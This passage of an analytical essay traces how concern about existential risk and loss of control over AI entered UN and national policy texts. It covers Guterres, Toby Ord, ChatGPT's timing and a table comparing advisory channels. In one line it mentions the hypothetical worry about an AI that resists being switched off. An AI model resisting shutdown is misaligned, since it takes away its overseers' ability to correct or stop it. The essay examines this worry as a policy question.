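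The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, was one of the outside experts who contributed. He advised that international institutions should prepare for risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Guterres made the same recommendation, as Oxford researchers had for some time. In a report on existential risks, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) had asked for more international attention to them and better plans for severe engineered pandemics.

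Ord's is the clearest case of a specialist in existential risk advising on a major UN text that then used the field's language. Covid-19 could also explain that language, because in 2021 every government had just seen what a global disaster could do, and Guterres used the pandemic to argue for preparing for other dangers. Both explanations can be true, since the pandemic made the subject urgent and Ord could help describe it.

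AI had a small part in Guterres's proposals. His examples of extreme risks were a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster, and "technological or scientific developments gone awry". AI would fit the last of these, but he did not name it there. He mentioned it under a proposed Global Digital Compact, where he suggested regulation to ensure AI was "aligned with shared global values". Safety researchers use "alignment" for the problem of giving a system the right goals, but finm and ab thought the similar wording might be a coincidence. They also warned that ambitious talk in diplomacy usually fails to produce concrete changes.

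By June 2023 Guterres was much more direct. He said the alarm bells over generative AI were deafening, and loudest from its developers. According to *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?*, he said scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He added that the world must take those warnings seriously. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

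Guterres was reporting other people's judgement and did not say that he shared it. But in less than two years, his focus had narrowed from technology gone wrong in general to AI in particular.

### Was it the advice or ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two statements. The timing strongly suggests that the technology was the main reason for the change, and for the UN advisory body that Guterres formed later in 2023. Advisers had been making the argument about control since at least 2015, but before ChatGPT they had gained only a few paragraphs and footnotes. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* similarly attributes the growing awareness of risk among scientists and policymakers to AI's perceived potential and the pace of its development.

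The public warnings of 2023 are harder to separate from the earlier advice, because some of the same people gave both. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2015 open letter and the 2023 statement, while Yann LeCun signed only the letter. Bengio has changed his mind since 2017, which suggests that the technology did more to prompt the warnings than the ties among these people did.

ChatGPT explains only part of the response. New users would more naturally have worried about homework, jobs or false information than about a machine that resists being switched off, and governments could have held a summit on any of the first three concerns. They discussed loss of control partly because researchers had already worked out the argument and well-known scientists were ready to present it. Most plausibly, ChatGPT largely determined the timing of government action, and the earlier work influenced the topics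 governments discussed.

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that long-term AI risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. Critics thought it was getting too much attention, and *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Sceptics had made the same objection in 2016, when long-term risk had taken up very little official time.

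### The channels compared

The table compares the main channels. The times run from the formal start of each process to its text.

| Channel | Who chose the experts | Who approved the text | Time to text | Legal force | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Officials | A committee of officials | 5 months | None | Four paragraphs, with "little impact" on policy |
| House of Commons inquiry, 2016 | Volunteers wrote in; MPs chose witnesses | MPs | 7 months | None, but the government replied | A warning in the introduction |
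| UNICRI and ITU meetings, 2015–17 | UN staff and partners | UN staff, for their own reports | Weeks or months | None | Speakers raised it |
| Weapons talks, 2014–19 | States and organisers | All parties, by consensus | 5½ years | None | None |
| EU expert group, 2018–19 | European Commission | The members, by consensus | 10 months | None, though the AI Act took up parts | One paragraph and a footnote |
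| OECD principles, 2018–19 | Mostly governments and advisory committees | Member governments | 1 year | Political commitment | None |
| UN digital cooperation panel, 2018–19 | Secretary-General | The members | 11 months | None | A hint at "over-the-horizon concerns" |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2019–21 | Director-General | Member states | 2 years | Not binding, but states report on it | None on loss of control |
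| UN scientific panel, 2026 | General Assembly | The members | 4 months | None | Loss of control, in the summary and main text |

The effect of consensus is easiest to isolate in the EU's expert group, whose task and powers stayed the same between December 2018 and April 2019. In that period, the group dropped its explanation of long-term risk as members tried to reach final agreement. The weapons talks, where any state could block the principles, fit the same pattern. Consensus was not necessary for this result, however, since American officials set long-term risk aside in 2016 without needing any outside adviser to agree.

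A body's mandate affected what people said even before anyone had to approve it, as at ITU's summit on the development goals. The digital cooperation panel and the scientific panel both approved their own texts, and neither could bind anyone, yet only the scientific panel, which had a mandate to assess the risks of AI, wrote much about losing control of it. The mandate can't fully explain this difference, because AI advanced during the seven years between the panels.

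The choice of members also seems to matter. The OECD's expert group included nobody from the best-known institutes on long-term risk and left the subject out, while the EU's group had some interested members and kept a paragraph on it. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, was the most explicit. But three cases are too few to prove much, and the causation may run the other way, because people who already take a risk seriously are more likely to appoint members who study it.

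The most serious limit was a lack of power to act, because it applied even when the advisers got their words into the text. The American research plan of 2016 and the Beijing principles both named the risks of very advanced AI but made no office responsible for them. Price's proposal failed because Britain created a permanent body but gave it no duty to study the long term. Advisers needed both a text that named the risk and an institution responsible for acting on it, and they rarely got both before 2023.

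### The case for slow advice

Defenders of early advice can reply that this is the wrong test, because advisers in 2016 could not expect their advice to lead to a law, but they could give officials a vocabulary and get to know people who would matter later.

Nathan and Hyams heard one good example from an interviewee who works to influence legislators. The interviewee had persuaded a senior staffer in the US Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention, although the member of Congress did not much care about the subject. The interviewee helped the staffer change a small piece of wording in a directive, and as a result a significant amount of money went to ethics research on the risk. The story comes from the person claiming the success, but it describes a specific mechanism that someone with access to the directive could check.

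At the UN, Guterres proposed the Global Digital Compact in 2021, and governments used it three years later to commit themselves to a scientific panel on AI. Amandeep Gill, whose office supports the scientific panel, had earlier worked on the weapons talks and the digital cooperation panel. These links show that the earlier work provided a process and experienced people, but not that it passed on concern about long-term risk. The compact was mostly about other things, and neither of Gill's earlier groups said much about AGI.

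The vocabulary did spread to officials. *Global existential risks* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, cites both Bostrom and Ord. But it ends with the same unsettled question that divided advisers in 2016, which is how governments should split limited money and attention among threats with very different likelihoods and timescales.

In another Canadian foresight paper, the Government of Canada (2023) attributed the momentum of the idea of existential risk to the fame of its founders, endorsements from technology billionaires, the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It expected these to keep existential risks on the agenda of the UN's 2024 summit on the future. It also reported growing scepticism about the idea's philosophical foundations and the motives of some prominent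 supporters. This is evidence that the idea had influence, but that influence depended on its supporters' reputations and could disappear if they lost them.

If contact with these researchers made the difference, the governments that had it longest should have acted first when the technology improved. Britain fits this prediction, since it had Bostrom's institute, CSER and DeepMind, and it held the first AI safety summit. But it also wanted to be seen as a leader in AI, which would have been reason enough to host one. The researchers' concerns also do not seem to have reached ministers through the government's formal advisers, since the interim chair of its own data ethics centre sent a minister a sceptical letter five months before the summit.
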